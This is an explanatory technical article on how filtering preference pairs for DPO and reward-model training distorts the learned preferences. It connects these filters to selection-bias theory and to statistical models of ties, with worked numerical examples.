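# How filtering rules for preference pairs shape what a model learns

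## From a pair of answers to a training signal, and where filters act

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and then learns from example conversations how to answer requests (supervised fine-tuning). Many developers add a further stage, preference training, in which the model learns from preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one labelled worse (the rejected response). Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the change carries over to similar responses on other prompts.

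Developers rarely train on every pair they could form. They discard pairs whose answers have scores that are too similar, pairs in which both answers are poor, or pairs on which annotators disagree. A filtering rule is any rule that decides which candidate pairs enter training. Papers often describe these rules in only a line or an appendix, but the rules can change what the model learns because the training objective is an average over the remaining pairs. Most experiments on this effect use models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and chat benchmarks scored by another model. It is largely unknown how far their results apply to much larger models or to human readers.

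### How a pair comes about, and where pairs drop out

LLM-jp-4 is a family of open Japanese models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) documents its preference data in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

1. Sample. They drew prompts mostly at random from the fine-tuning data and sampled four responses to each from the model they were about to train.
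2. Score. A larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, rated every response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, or from 1 to 5 for safety on safety prompts.
3. Pair. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response the rejected one. Where several responses shared the lowest score, up to two of them served as rejected responses.
4. Filter. A helpfulness pair stayed if its better response scored above 6 and the two scores lay at least 2 points apart. For safety pairs the limits were 3 and 1. Pairs also dropped out when one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn a preference for length.
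5. Train. After a last cut for responses longer than 64,000 tokens (word fragments), 154,561 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

The scorer is whatever rates the responses, here gpt-oss-120b. The score gap, often called the margin in papers, is the scorer's rating of the chosen response minus its rating of the rejected one. The threshold is the smallest gap or score that a pair needs to be kept.

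Only step 4 is called filtering, but candidates are lost at all five steps. Before sampling, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, discarded every prompt on which four different models agreed. At the sampling step, a behaviour that no response shows is excluded from every pair, because training operates only on sampled responses, as Song (2026) stresses in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of such data pipelines. At the scoring step, the recipe in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) removes responses that are malformed or that received a malformed evaluation.

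Choosing which responses to pair can discard more possible pairs than any explicit filter. Four responses make six possible pairs, and the LLM-jp-4 recipe uses one or two of them. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 translations of each sentence and took the best and the worst as their clear preference pair, which is one of 496 possible pairs.

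The threshold determines how many pairs are left. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate an 8-billion-parameter model's samples, along with one answer from GPT-4o itself, on a scale from 0 to 6. A threshold of 1 point left 148,764 pairs, 2 points left 55,402, 3 points left 24,926, 4 points left 13,575, and 5 points left 1,815, about 1% of the number left at 1 point.

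Some subjects lose more pairs than others. One mathematics source in the LLM-jp-4 data supplied 5,000 pairs (evidently a cap) when the smaller model reasoned briefly, but only 874 when it reasoned at length. Liu and colleagues list only the pairs that remained, so we can only guess at the cause. Long reasoning may have run into the token limit, or four correct solutions may have scored too similarly to form a pair.

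### What a label is evidence of

To turn labels into a training signal, researchers need an assumption about where labels come from. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response to a prompt an underlying reward R, and the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

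The difference R(A) − R(B) is the true gap. A true gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of judgments favour A, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The true gap equals the log-odds of the preference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that A wins to the probability that B wins. Nobody observes the true gap, because a label records only one draw from these probabilities. The formula does not allow for ties.

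The older way to use such labels is to train a reward model, a separate network that outputs an estimate of R for any response. With c for the chosen response and r for the rejected one, its loss on one pair is

−log σ(R(c) − R(r))

and training minimises the average over all pairs in the dataset. The loss is small when the network puts the chosen response well above the rejected one. Developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses with high estimated reward.

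Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate network. It starts from the goal that reinforcement learning was already pursuing: earn high reward, but pay a penalty, scaled by a number β, for drifting from the reference model, which is the model as it stood when preference training began. That problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(R/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the solution gives the reward as β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Writing π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model, what remains is the implicit gap:

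d = β·log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β·log[π(r)/π₀(r)]

The quantity d measures how much more the model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one since training began. The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(d) over the pairs, which is the reward-model loss with d in place of the reward difference.

### Why every pair starts with the same weight

At each training step, a pair pushes the model toward making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the push is proportional to β·σ(−d), so DPO concentrates on pairs the model has not yet fitted. The weight σ(−d) falls from 0.88 at d = −2, where the model has the two responses in the wrong order, to 0.12 at d = 2, where it has separated them in the right order.

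At the first step, though, the model in training is a copy of the reference model, so both ratios inside d equal one, both logarithms are zero, and σ(0) is one half. Tsai and colleagues point out that this holds for every pair regardless of its score gap. A pair rated 9 against 2 starts with the same weight as one rated 7 against 6.

This holds even when both answers have the same score. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on learning from ties, gives an example from a widely used dataset in which two answers correctly name the profession of the dancer Ninette de Valois and both score 8.5. One answer also states a confidence of 95%. The dataset marks that answer as chosen, and DPO starts training the model towards it with a weight of one half.

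Pairs with equal weights can still have unequal effects, because two nearly identical responses pull the model in nearly opposite directions and mostly cancel. The weights also soon spread apart as the model fits some pairs faster than others, depending on its progress and the text of the responses. Once the scorer has settled which response is better, the size of the score gap affects ordinary DPO only in that it determines whether the pair is in the dataset.

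### What the loss aims at

Suppose the dataset contained the same two responses many times over, and a share p of the labels favoured the first. The average loss is then lowest when σ(d) = p, that is, when the implicit gap equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Substituting the definition of d gives the ideal DPO solution, which Chen and colleagues state in this form:

π(c)/π(r) = π₀(c)/π₀(r) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

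The model should keep the reference model's ratio between the two responses and multiply it by the odds of the preference, raised to the power 1/β. Take a mild preference, p = 0.6, and the common setting β = 0.1. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, the power is 10, and 1.5 to the tenth is about 58. Six people in ten preferring one answer is enough to make that answer 58 times more likely, relative to the other, than it was before. (Spread over a 200-token answer, this is a change of about 2% per token, which is why it does not look absurd in practice.)

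| Share p favouring the chosen response | Odds | Growth of the ratio at β = 0.1 | Growth at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 58 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | about 4,800 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | about 3.5 billion | 81 |

Liu and colleagues trained LLM-jp-4 with β = 0.5, and *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of small models, reports β = 0.1, so both columns show settings used in practice.

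A pair on which opinion divides evenly, as in the top row, still has a definite target, which is to leave the reference ratio unchanged. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a form of regularization, because even pairs keep the model near where it started, and a developer who deletes them loses that effect.

In real datasets, most pairs carry one label, so within a single pair p is 1 and the best d is infinite. But d stays finite because training stops after an epoch or two and because similar pairs elsewhere carry opposing labels. The effective p is therefore the share of labels favoring one kind of answer among the similar pairs that survived filtering. If a filtering rule raises that share from 0.6 to 0.7 for some kind of comparison, the target at β = 0.1 rises from 58-fold to about 4,800-fold, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

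### Where score gaps come from

Filters depend on a number that stands in for the true gap, and developers obtain it in four ways.

Human annotators can mark how strongly they prefer one answer to another. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs with similar responses.

A judging model can rate each answer on a scale. In UltraFeedback, the dataset behind much of the research on filtering, GPT-4 rated four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Yu and colleagues scored answers in finer detail, using a separate checklist for each prompt. They ran the judge three times independently and took the median score for each item.

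An external reward model can also supply the scores, as one did for the writing pairs in *Index SLM Technical Report*. If the model was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the gaps between its scores estimate log-odds, so they are at least in the right units.

The fourth source is the implicit gap, d, of a model trained with DPO. Chen and colleagues needed it for a set of human-judged summaries that recorded which summary won but not how strongly it was preferred. They trained once on all the pairs, computed d for each, and treated the pair with the smallest gap under each prompt as a tie. These ties made up 15.3% of the data. They had to train first because before training, d is zero for every pair and can't be used to rank them.

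A two-point gap on a ten-point rating scale is not equivalent to a true gap of 2, which would mean that 88% of people prefer the same answer. Tsai and colleagues call a large rating gap only a proxy for a large calibrated reward gap, and the same caution applies to every threshold in the published recipes.

### The rules in published recipes

The most familiar rule, used in Llama 3 and LLM-jp-4, requires a minimum gap between the two answers' scores. The mildest version, used in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals*, removes only exact ties.

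Pairing the best sample with the worst gets a similar result without a threshold. Qwen2's developers did this in 2024 with a reward model as scorer, and the practice continues in the *Bootstrapping* recipe and in LLM-jp-4, which adds a minimum gap. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes an online version. The model writes 12 answers per prompt during training, and a judge picks a good one and a bad one.

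Quality floors filter pairs by how high the scores are. LLM-jp-4 requires a good chosen response. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe documents, discards a pair when both scores fall below 800. The data toolkit in *CuratorKIT* (2026) is stricter and requires the chosen response to clear a threshold and the rejected one to fall below it. This excludes pairs of two good answers, even when one is clearly better.

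Other rules use a language model's own probabilities. *P²-DPO* (2026), on image-reading models, keeps pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the reference model and drops pairs in which either response is much more likely than the other. A baseline in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) removes the 5% or 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit gap during training. Some rules instead require annotators to agree, and others filter by side features such as length.

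Recipes often combine several of these filters. Yu and colleagues required a nearly flawless chosen response, a definite flaw in the rejected one, and a minimum gap between the two. They then kept the four pairs with the widest gaps for each prompt and let no response appear more than twice. With so many rules combined, a comparison with unfiltered data cannot show which of them caused any difference.

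Selecting pairs by score is common but not universal. For part of the data behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family, the developers used model size instead of a score, expecting a strong model's answer to be better than a weak one's. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 pairs set a response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 against one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, another 125,000 came from a GPT judge, and 10,000 covered longer conversations. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a more direct alternative to discarding close pairs. Training uses the reward model's probability that an answer wins in place of a hard label, so the model learns only a weak preference from a pair rated at 55%. All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods, and Liu and colleagues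 note that many builders of leading models do not disclose the full process.

### How many pairs are close

A gap rule can remove many pairs from the standard datasets because close pairs are very common in them. Guo and colleagues found identical scores in 17.0% of the 383,000 pairs that UltraFeedback's responses can form, or roughly 65,000 pairs. The share is 12.1% in the binarized version, which many experiments use because it reduces each prompt to one ready-made pair. Human voters declare ties more often. In a public set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, 29.4% of comparisons ended in a tie.

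Many more pairs are near-ties. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) plots the score gaps in a 61,000-pair version of UltraFeedback and in another set of 7,000 pairs. In both, about half the pairs have a gap below 1.0. Only 7,387 of the UltraFeedback pairs, or 12%, have a gap below 0.5. Guo and colleagues report almost exactly the same share of exact ties for the binarized version, so most of those 7,387 pairs are probably ties. Most of the pairs with gaps below 1.0 therefore fall between 0.5 and 1.0. A threshold of one point, which sounds lenient on a ten-point scale, would discard about half of the dataset.

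Some of the tests that researchers use to choose a scorer also leave out close pairs. Yu and colleagues compared judging models on five benchmarks, from which they removed all ties, the pairs in which people saw no difference, to focus on clear preferences. The resulting accuracies, mostly between 65% and 90%, therefore don't measure how often a judge would report a difference where people saw none.

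## When selecting data changes what is estimated

Statisticians have already worked out how discarding data changes an estimate. Epidemiologists recruit patients because they are ill, and economists see wages only for people who have jobs. In both fields, the resulting bias depends less on how much data is missing than on why it is missing, and the same is true when a rule filters preference pairs.

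To apply the theory, we can call the two responses A and B, in arbitrary order, because "chosen" and "rejected" already contain the label. A candidate pair has an input, made up of the prompt and both responses, and a label, either "A wins" or "B wins". *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) separates four cases, in which the decision to keep an example depends on neither the input nor the label, on the input alone, on the label alone, or on both.

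The wording of a filtering rule often doesn't make clear whether selection depends only on the input or also on the label. Suppose people labeled the pairs, a separate reward model scored the responses, and the recipe asks for "a gap of at least 1". If the developer drops every pair whose scores differ by less than one point, regardless of which response people preferred, selection depends only on the input. If the developer instead requires the chosen response to score at least one point above the rejected one, selection also depends on the label, so two pairs with identical texts but opposite labels can be treated differently.

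### Selection on the prompt and responses

When a rule depends only on the input, the share of labels favouring A is the same among kept pairs as among all pairs with that input:

P(A wins | input, kept) = P(A wins | input)

For a given prompt and pair of responses, knowing that the pair passed the filter adds no information about which response won. If 70% of people prefer A and a length rule keeps the pair, 70% of its labels still favour A.

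Zadrozny demonstrated this with logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a weighted sum of features. (A Bradley–Terry reward model also models log-odds, but as a difference of rewards.) She generated 1,000 points with feature values between −10 and 10, then kept points with a probability that rose with the feature, so few negative values remained. The fitted curve hardly changed. On a census dataset, she made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people, and tested on everyone. The extra error of logistic regression shrank as the training sample grew. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that assumes features are independent within each class, got worse as the biased sample grew.

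A short proof in Tian (2024), *Lecture 3*, explains the result. At any input, the expected loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the true one, and any other probability adds excess loss. The total excess loss is a weighted average of the excess at each input, and a filter on inputs changes only the weights. If some setting of the model makes the excess zero at every input, that setting is best under any weights. Tian credits the original analysis to Shimodaira's 2000 paper on what statisticians now call covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs while the relation between input and label stays fixed.

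The result depends on two conditions, and preference filters can break both. Zadrozny required every input to have some chance of being kept. A threshold removes every pair below it, so the log-odds stay correct in the kept region, but the model has to extrapolate everywhere else.

The other condition is that the model can express the true relation. Zadrozny's 2004 paper classed logistic regression as immune to selection on inputs. *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, by Fan, Davidson, Zadrozny and colleagues, corrected this. It argues that no method is immune in itself, and that logistic regression is safe on a dataset whose true relation it can represent, but otherwise its best fit changes with the mix of inputs.

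A small example shows how much filtering can change the fitted model. Suppose each supporting detail adds 0.5 to an answer's reward up to the fifth detail, and each further one subtracts 0.5 because the answer becomes tedious. When two answers differ by one detail, 62% of people prefer the longer one if it has at most five details, but only 38% do if it has more. Suppose also that the reward model has a single slope, so that reward is w times the number of details. If a length filter leaves only pairs with at most five details, the best w is 0.5, which gives the correct preference rate for every remaining pair. But the same model predicts that 62% of people will prefer nine details to eight, when only 38% do.

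With pairs from both sides, the best slope depends on the mixture. It is 0 if half the pairs come from each side, and about 0.3 if four-fifths come from the short side. A model with a separate slope beyond the fifth detail could represent the true relationship, but the loss on the filtered data would not depend on that slope, so training would leave it at its initial value.

A language model is far more flexible than a single slope, but it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it may be unable to express the true rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO, like the single-slope fit, then finds the rewards closest to the true ones among those the model can express, with closeness weighted by how often each comparison occurs in the data. These weights affect which rewards DPO finds unless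 the model can express the true ones.

Their example has three responses: a middling one with reward 2, the best with reward 3 and a poor one with reward 1. The model has one parameter θ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it cannot raise the middling response without lowering the best. It starts with θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Suppose nearly all the pairs compare middling with poor. People prefer middling, so θ rises. At β = 1 the probabilities end at about 67% for middling, 9% for best and 24% for poor, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If nearly all the pairs compare middling with best, the best response rises to 51% and the average reward to 2.2. The labels come from the same true rewards in both datasets, and only the counts differ. (A filter that kept only the widest gap, best against poor, would also move θ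 in the right direction, so the example is no argument against gap rules in particular.)

Developers often use a β of 0.1, but Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the model close to its starting point. They also tested a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term for each response so that the model's own parameters need not absorb the mismatch. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gain fits the theory but is indirect evidence, because the extra terms may help for other reasons and this comparison does not vary the pair counts. Without assuming the Bradley–Terry model, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives a DPO optimum that depends on where the chosen and rejected responses come from and can lie far from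 the one reinforcement learning would reach.

### Selection on the label

Suppose a rule keeps a pair with probability s₁ when A won and with probability s₀ when B won. Out of many labels on the same comparison, a share p favour A. After filtering, the kept A-wins make up p·s₁ of the original labels and the kept B-wins (1 − p)·s₀. The odds among kept labels are therefore

[p/(1 − p)] × [s₁/s₀]

and taking logarithms gives

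log-odds among kept pairs = original log-odds + log(s₁/s₀)

The added term is zero whenever the two probabilities are equal, no matter how small they are. If they differ, a larger sample does not remove the shift and only gives a more precise estimate of the shifted value. Fithian and Hastie (2014) derive the same formula in *Local case-control sampling* and point out that it also holds when the two probabilities vary from input to input.

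Epidemiologists deal with such a shift in case-control studies of rare diseases, where they recruit most of the patients they can find but only a small fraction of healthy people. If they take every patient and 1% of healthy people, they add log(100), about 4.6, to everyone's log-odds of disease. This is harmless for most purposes because the whole shift goes into the logistic regression's intercept, a constant that applies to everyone. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can analyse such data as if they had followed healthy people forward in time and still get the right odds ratios and standard errors for each risk factor.

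*Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, a textbook chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), stresses the underlying assumption that the chance of entering the study may depend on disease but not on the exposures under study. If a hospital was more likely to recruit smokers with cancer than non-smokers with cancer, part of the shift would appear in the coefficient for smoking.

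Preference filters usually resemble that hospital. The names A and B are arbitrary, so a label-dependent rule favours wins by responses with some property, such as a high score or a certain style, rather than wins by A. The term log(s₁/s₀) is then positive when A has the property and negative when B has it. The Bradley–Terry model has no intercept, and an intercept could not absorb a term whose sign varies between pairs anyway. The term therefore shifts the learned rewards, which overstate how much people value the property.

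Even with an intercept, selecting data by outcome can change a regression's other coefficients if the model is wrong. Fithian and Hastie describe a hypothetical disease for which eating oatmeal raises the risk for the 10% of people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. Their regression allows only one oatmeal effect for the whole population. It estimates that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4 when fitted to the full population, because most of the illness occurs in the high-risk group. The estimate falls to 0.44 when the regression is fitted to equal numbers of patients and healthy people. This sampling raises the log-odds of every group by the same amount, which gives the low-risk majority enough influence on the fit to reverse the direction of the estimated effect.

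### Keeping the labels that a scorer agrees with

A common way to clean a dataset is to compare each label with a trusted scorer's ranking. Suppose a filter keeps every label that matches the ranking and 20% of those that don't. If 60% of people prefer A and the scorer also ranks A higher, then out of 100 labels the filter keeps all 60 A-wins and 8 of the 40 B-wins. A's share rises from 0.60 to 60/68, or 0.88. The formula gives the same answer. Adding log(1/0.2) = 1.61 to the original log-odds of 0.41 gives 2.02, and σ(2.02) = 0.88.

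| Share of people preferring A | Share among kept labels, scorer ranks A higher | Share among kept labels, scorer ranks B higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

In the right-hand column, the scorer's ranking is opposite to the majority's in every row but the first, and the scorer's ranking usually prevails. The human labels prevail only when more than 83% of people prefer the response the scorer ranked lower. When people are evenly split, the target should leave the reference model's ratio unchanged, but it becomes a five-to-one preference for the response the scorer ranked higher.

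If the filter removes every pair whose label disagrees with the scorer, all the remaining labels match the scorer's order. The log-odds among kept pairs are then infinite, so no finite implicit gap minimises the loss on them. Human judgments still affect how often a comparison appears, since one that splits people 60–40 loses more of its copies than one that splits them 95–5, but they don't affect which response is labelled as preferred.

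Such filters would remove many pairs from the standard datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several of them with an independent reward model, which agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four, including UltraFeedback and the human-rated HelpSteer. Keeping only the pairs on which the model and the label agree would discard 20–30% of each of those four. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) applied a strict agreement rule to tens of millions of unverified pairs and kept about 5 million. For a pair to be kept, its label had to match the preference of a reward model trained on human-verified data, and also that of either a set of judging models or the project's best reward model so far.

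The argument for these filters is that many mismatches are labelling mistakes. Suppose 95% of people prefer A, but careless annotators flip one label in five, so only 77% of the labels favour A. The filter that keeps 20% of mismatches raises that share to 94%, close to the true 95%. If instead 77% of people prefer A and the labels are accurate, the same filter still produces 94%, which overstates the preference by 17 percentage points. The labels look the same in both cases, so a developer needs outside evidence about how often annotators err. *When Data is the Algorithm* describes pairs whose labels disagree with its scorer as only "potentially misaligned".

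### Selection on the noise behind a score

In the LLM-jp-4 recipe and many others, the same two ratings determine which response is chosen and whether the pair is kept. These ratings contain error, since a judge may rate the same response differently if asked twice. Errors that put a pair over the threshold therefore also help decide which response is labeled as chosen.

Heckman (1979) analysed this structure in economics in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*. The standard example is estimating how much education raises wages using data only from people who have jobs. People with little schooling are more likely to have a job if they could earn more because of something the survey didn't record, such as an unusual skill. Highly educated people tend to have jobs even without such an advantage. Among workers, the less educated therefore have larger unrecorded advantages on average,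 so the estimate understates how much schooling raises wages.

Selection distorts score gaps in the same way. Suppose the scorer's gap equals the true gap plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and only pairs in which A scores at least 1 point above B are kept. A pair with a true gap of 0.5 is kept only if its error is at least 0.5, and such errors average 1.14. A pair with a true gap of 2 is kept if its error is at least −1, and such errors average 0.29. The kept pairs therefore have average score gaps of 1.64 and 2.29. These differ by only 0.65, while the true gaps differ by 1.5, even though the scorer was unbiased on the full set.

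Heckman treated the average error among kept cases as a variable missing from the analysis, and estimated it in two steps.

1. Use the features of all cases, kept and discarded, to fit a model of the chance that each is kept. Heckman's method uses a probit model, which sets this chance to Φ(z), the area under the normal curve to the left of a weighted sum of features z.
2. For each kept case compute λ = φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ is the height of the normal curve, and add λ to the main regression as an extra feature.

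λ is the average error, in standard deviations, of cases selected with a given probability. In the example, it is 1.14 at z = −0.5 and 0.29 at z = 1. When λ is included in the regression, its coefficient accounts for the average error, so the other coefficients no longer absorb it.

The correction depends on strong assumptions. The analyst must have the features of the discarded cases, and the errors in the selection step and in the outcome must follow a joint normal distribution. A variable that affects selection but not the outcome also helps greatly. Without one, λ is only a nonlinear function of features already in the regression, and the analysis depends entirely on that nonlinearity. Zadrozny regards the restriction to linear regression as the method's main drawback. She writes that when selection depends on both input and label, there is no hope of learning the relation between them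 without an extra variable that accounts for the selection.

In *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) adapted the two steps to search engines, which learn from clicks and get none on results they did not show. They took queries and expert relevance ratings from a Yahoo dataset, simulated users who saw only the top k results, with k from 1 to 30, and trained ranking systems on the simulated clicks. The main alternative method gives extra weight to clicks on low-ranked results, but it cannot correct for results that users had no chance to see, because those have no clicks to weight. The Heckman version ranked relevant documents better than this alternative when users paid equal attention to all the results they saw, or when their attention fell mildly or moderately down the page. When attention fell steeply, it did worse than the alternative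 but still better than no correction.

A developer who filters preference pairs has one advantage over most economists, because the discarded pairs and the exact filtering rule are both on file. Economists' other assumptions fit preference data poorly. Judges rate in whole or half points and produce many exact ties, so the errors in their ratings are not normally distributed, and a reward over free text is not a linear function of a few features.

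### Where the rules fall on Rubin's map

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. His answer led to three classes that statisticians still use. Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same probability of being missing, as van Buuren puts it in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. They are missing at random if that probability depends only on observed data, and missing not at random if it depends on the missing values themselves. Zadrozny matched these classes, in order, to selection that depends on nothing, on inputs, and on both inputs and labels. Selection on labels alone, as in a case-control study, also belongs in the last class if one treats the discarded labels as the missing values.

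| What determines whether a pair stays | Example | Rubin's class | Log-odds among kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A random half of the data | Completely at random | Unchanged |
| Prompt and responses | A limit on the ratio of lengths | At random | Unchanged, but the best fit moves if the model is wrong |
| The label | Agreement with a scorer | Not at random | Shifted by log(s₁/s₀) |
| The noise that also set the label | A minimum gap between the scores that chose the winner | Not at random | Shifted by an amount that depends on the noise |

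Rubin showed that an analyst who maximises a likelihood may ignore the process that makes data missing if the data are missing at random and the parameters of that process are distinct from those under study. This result applies to reward-model training and DPO, which both maximise a likelihood. Some filters only appear to meet these conditions. For example, Chen and colleagues ranked summary pairs by the implicit gap of a model trained on those same pairs. DPO training raises the gap of each pair in the direction of its label, so the scores depended partly on the labels, and a filter that uses such scores also selects partly on the labels.

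### From a shifted target to a changed model

DPO divides log-odds by β to get response probabilities, so the ideal model also divides any distortion of the log-odds by β. The agreement filter that keeps 20% of mismatches adds log 5 to the log-odds. At β = 0.5, this multiplies the target ratio between the two responses by 5², or 25. At β = 0.1, the factor is 5¹⁰, about 9.8 million. A 60–40 preference that should make A 58 times more likely relative to B instead makes it about 560 million times more likely. Spread over a 200-token answer, the filter's factor is a change of roughly 8% per token. Reinforcement learning on a reward model with the same shift has the same ideal solution. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) distinguishes errors in the data and the reward model from a bias caused by the reinforcement learning procedure, and reports that this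 bias is also more severe at smaller β.

Training ends too early for real models to reach such targets. Write u for the change in the log-ratio between A and B since training began, so that the implicit gap is βu. When a share p of the labels favour A, the average push on u is

β × (p − σ(βu))

A smaller β puts the target further away and also weakens the push. Going from β = 0.5 to 0.1 makes the required u five times as large and the push five times as weak, so plain gradient descent at the same learning rate needs about 25 times as many steps to cover the same fraction of the distance. (Optimizers such as Adam rescale the pushes, which removes much of the second effect and leaves the first.)

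Stopping early limits the size of a distortion but doesn't change its direction, because the filter alters the push from the first step. At u = 0, the push is proportional to p − 0.5. For the 60–40 comparison, it is 0.10 on unfiltered labels and 0.38 after the agreement filter. If the scorer ranked B higher, the filtered push is −0.27, and training moves the model away from the answer most people prefer. If the filter keeps no mismatches, p is 1 and the push stays positive at every finite u. The learning rate and number of epochs then determine where the model ends up, and a 60–40 comparison has the same unlimited target as a 95–5 one.

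## Dropping ties and near-ties

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every comparison has a winner, but judges often report no preference. Developers can drop these ties, pick a winner for each at random, or train with a loss that treats a tie as a separate outcome. Most drop them. How dropping ties changes the learned gaps between scores depends on why judges report ties, which statisticians model in two standard ways.

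### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge cannot perceive small differences. The judge's impression of a pair is the true gap, written Δ here, plus random noise. If the impression favours A by more than a threshold α, the judge picks A, and if it favours B by more than α, the judge picks B. Any weaker impression leads to a tie. When the noise follows the logistic curve behind Bradley–Terry, the probabilities are

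P(A wins) = σ(Δ − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − α)

and ties take the rest. Papers usually quote the tie parameter θ = e^α, which is 1 when there are no ties.

Davidson (1970) began with a principle from choice theory, Luce's choice axiom. It requires the odds of a win for A against a win for B to depend only on the two strengths, so that they equal e^Δ. He then made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. With S = e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + 2ν, his model is

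P(A wins) = e^(Δ/2)/S

P(B wins) = e^(−Δ/2)/S

P(tie) = 2ν/S

where ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues, who built both models into DPO, chose θ = 3 and ν = 1. With these values, two equally good answers tie half the time under either model. Ties then become rarer at different speeds as the gap widens. At a true gap of 1, the Rao–Kupper model gives 42% ties and the Davidson model 47%. At a gap of 4, they give 5% and 21%.

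### What remains after the ties are gone

If a developer deletes every tie and fits Bradley–Terry to the remaining labels, the fitted gap is the logarithm of P(A wins)/P(B wins). Under Davidson's model, the shared denominator S cancels, so the ratio is e^(Δ/2)/e^(−Δ/2) = e^Δ and the log-odds are still Δ. Dropping ties therefore loses information but introduces no bias, whatever ν is.

Under Rao–Kupper, the ratio is σ(Δ − α)/σ(−Δ − α), and the log-odds become

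log[(1 + e^(Δ+α)) / (1 + e^(α−Δ))]

Near Δ = 0, this expression has a slope of 2σ(α), which is more than 1 whenever judges have a threshold, so small gaps grow by a fixed proportion. For large gaps, it approaches Δ + α, so these gaps grow by a fixed amount. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) puts it, the direction of a decisive judgment no longer follows a logistic curve in the gap.

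With θ = 3 and a true gap of 1, A wins 47.5% of judgments, B wins 10.9%, and 41.5% are ties. Dropping the ties leaves A with 81% of the labels, for log-odds of 1.47. Breaking each tie with a coin flip instead gives A 68% of the labels, for log-odds of 0.77.

| True gap | Rao–Kupper, ties dropped | Rao–Kupper, coin flip | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
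| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.61 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5.05 | 3.51 | 4 | 2 |

The second column is inflated because the threshold selects on the same noise that set the label. At a true gap of 1, 73% of impressions favour A. The threshold keeps 65% of these but only 41% of the impressions that favour B, because impressions that contradict the true gap are usually weak. The term log(s₁/s₀) from the previous section is then log(0.65/0.41), or 0.47, which equals the excess over 1.

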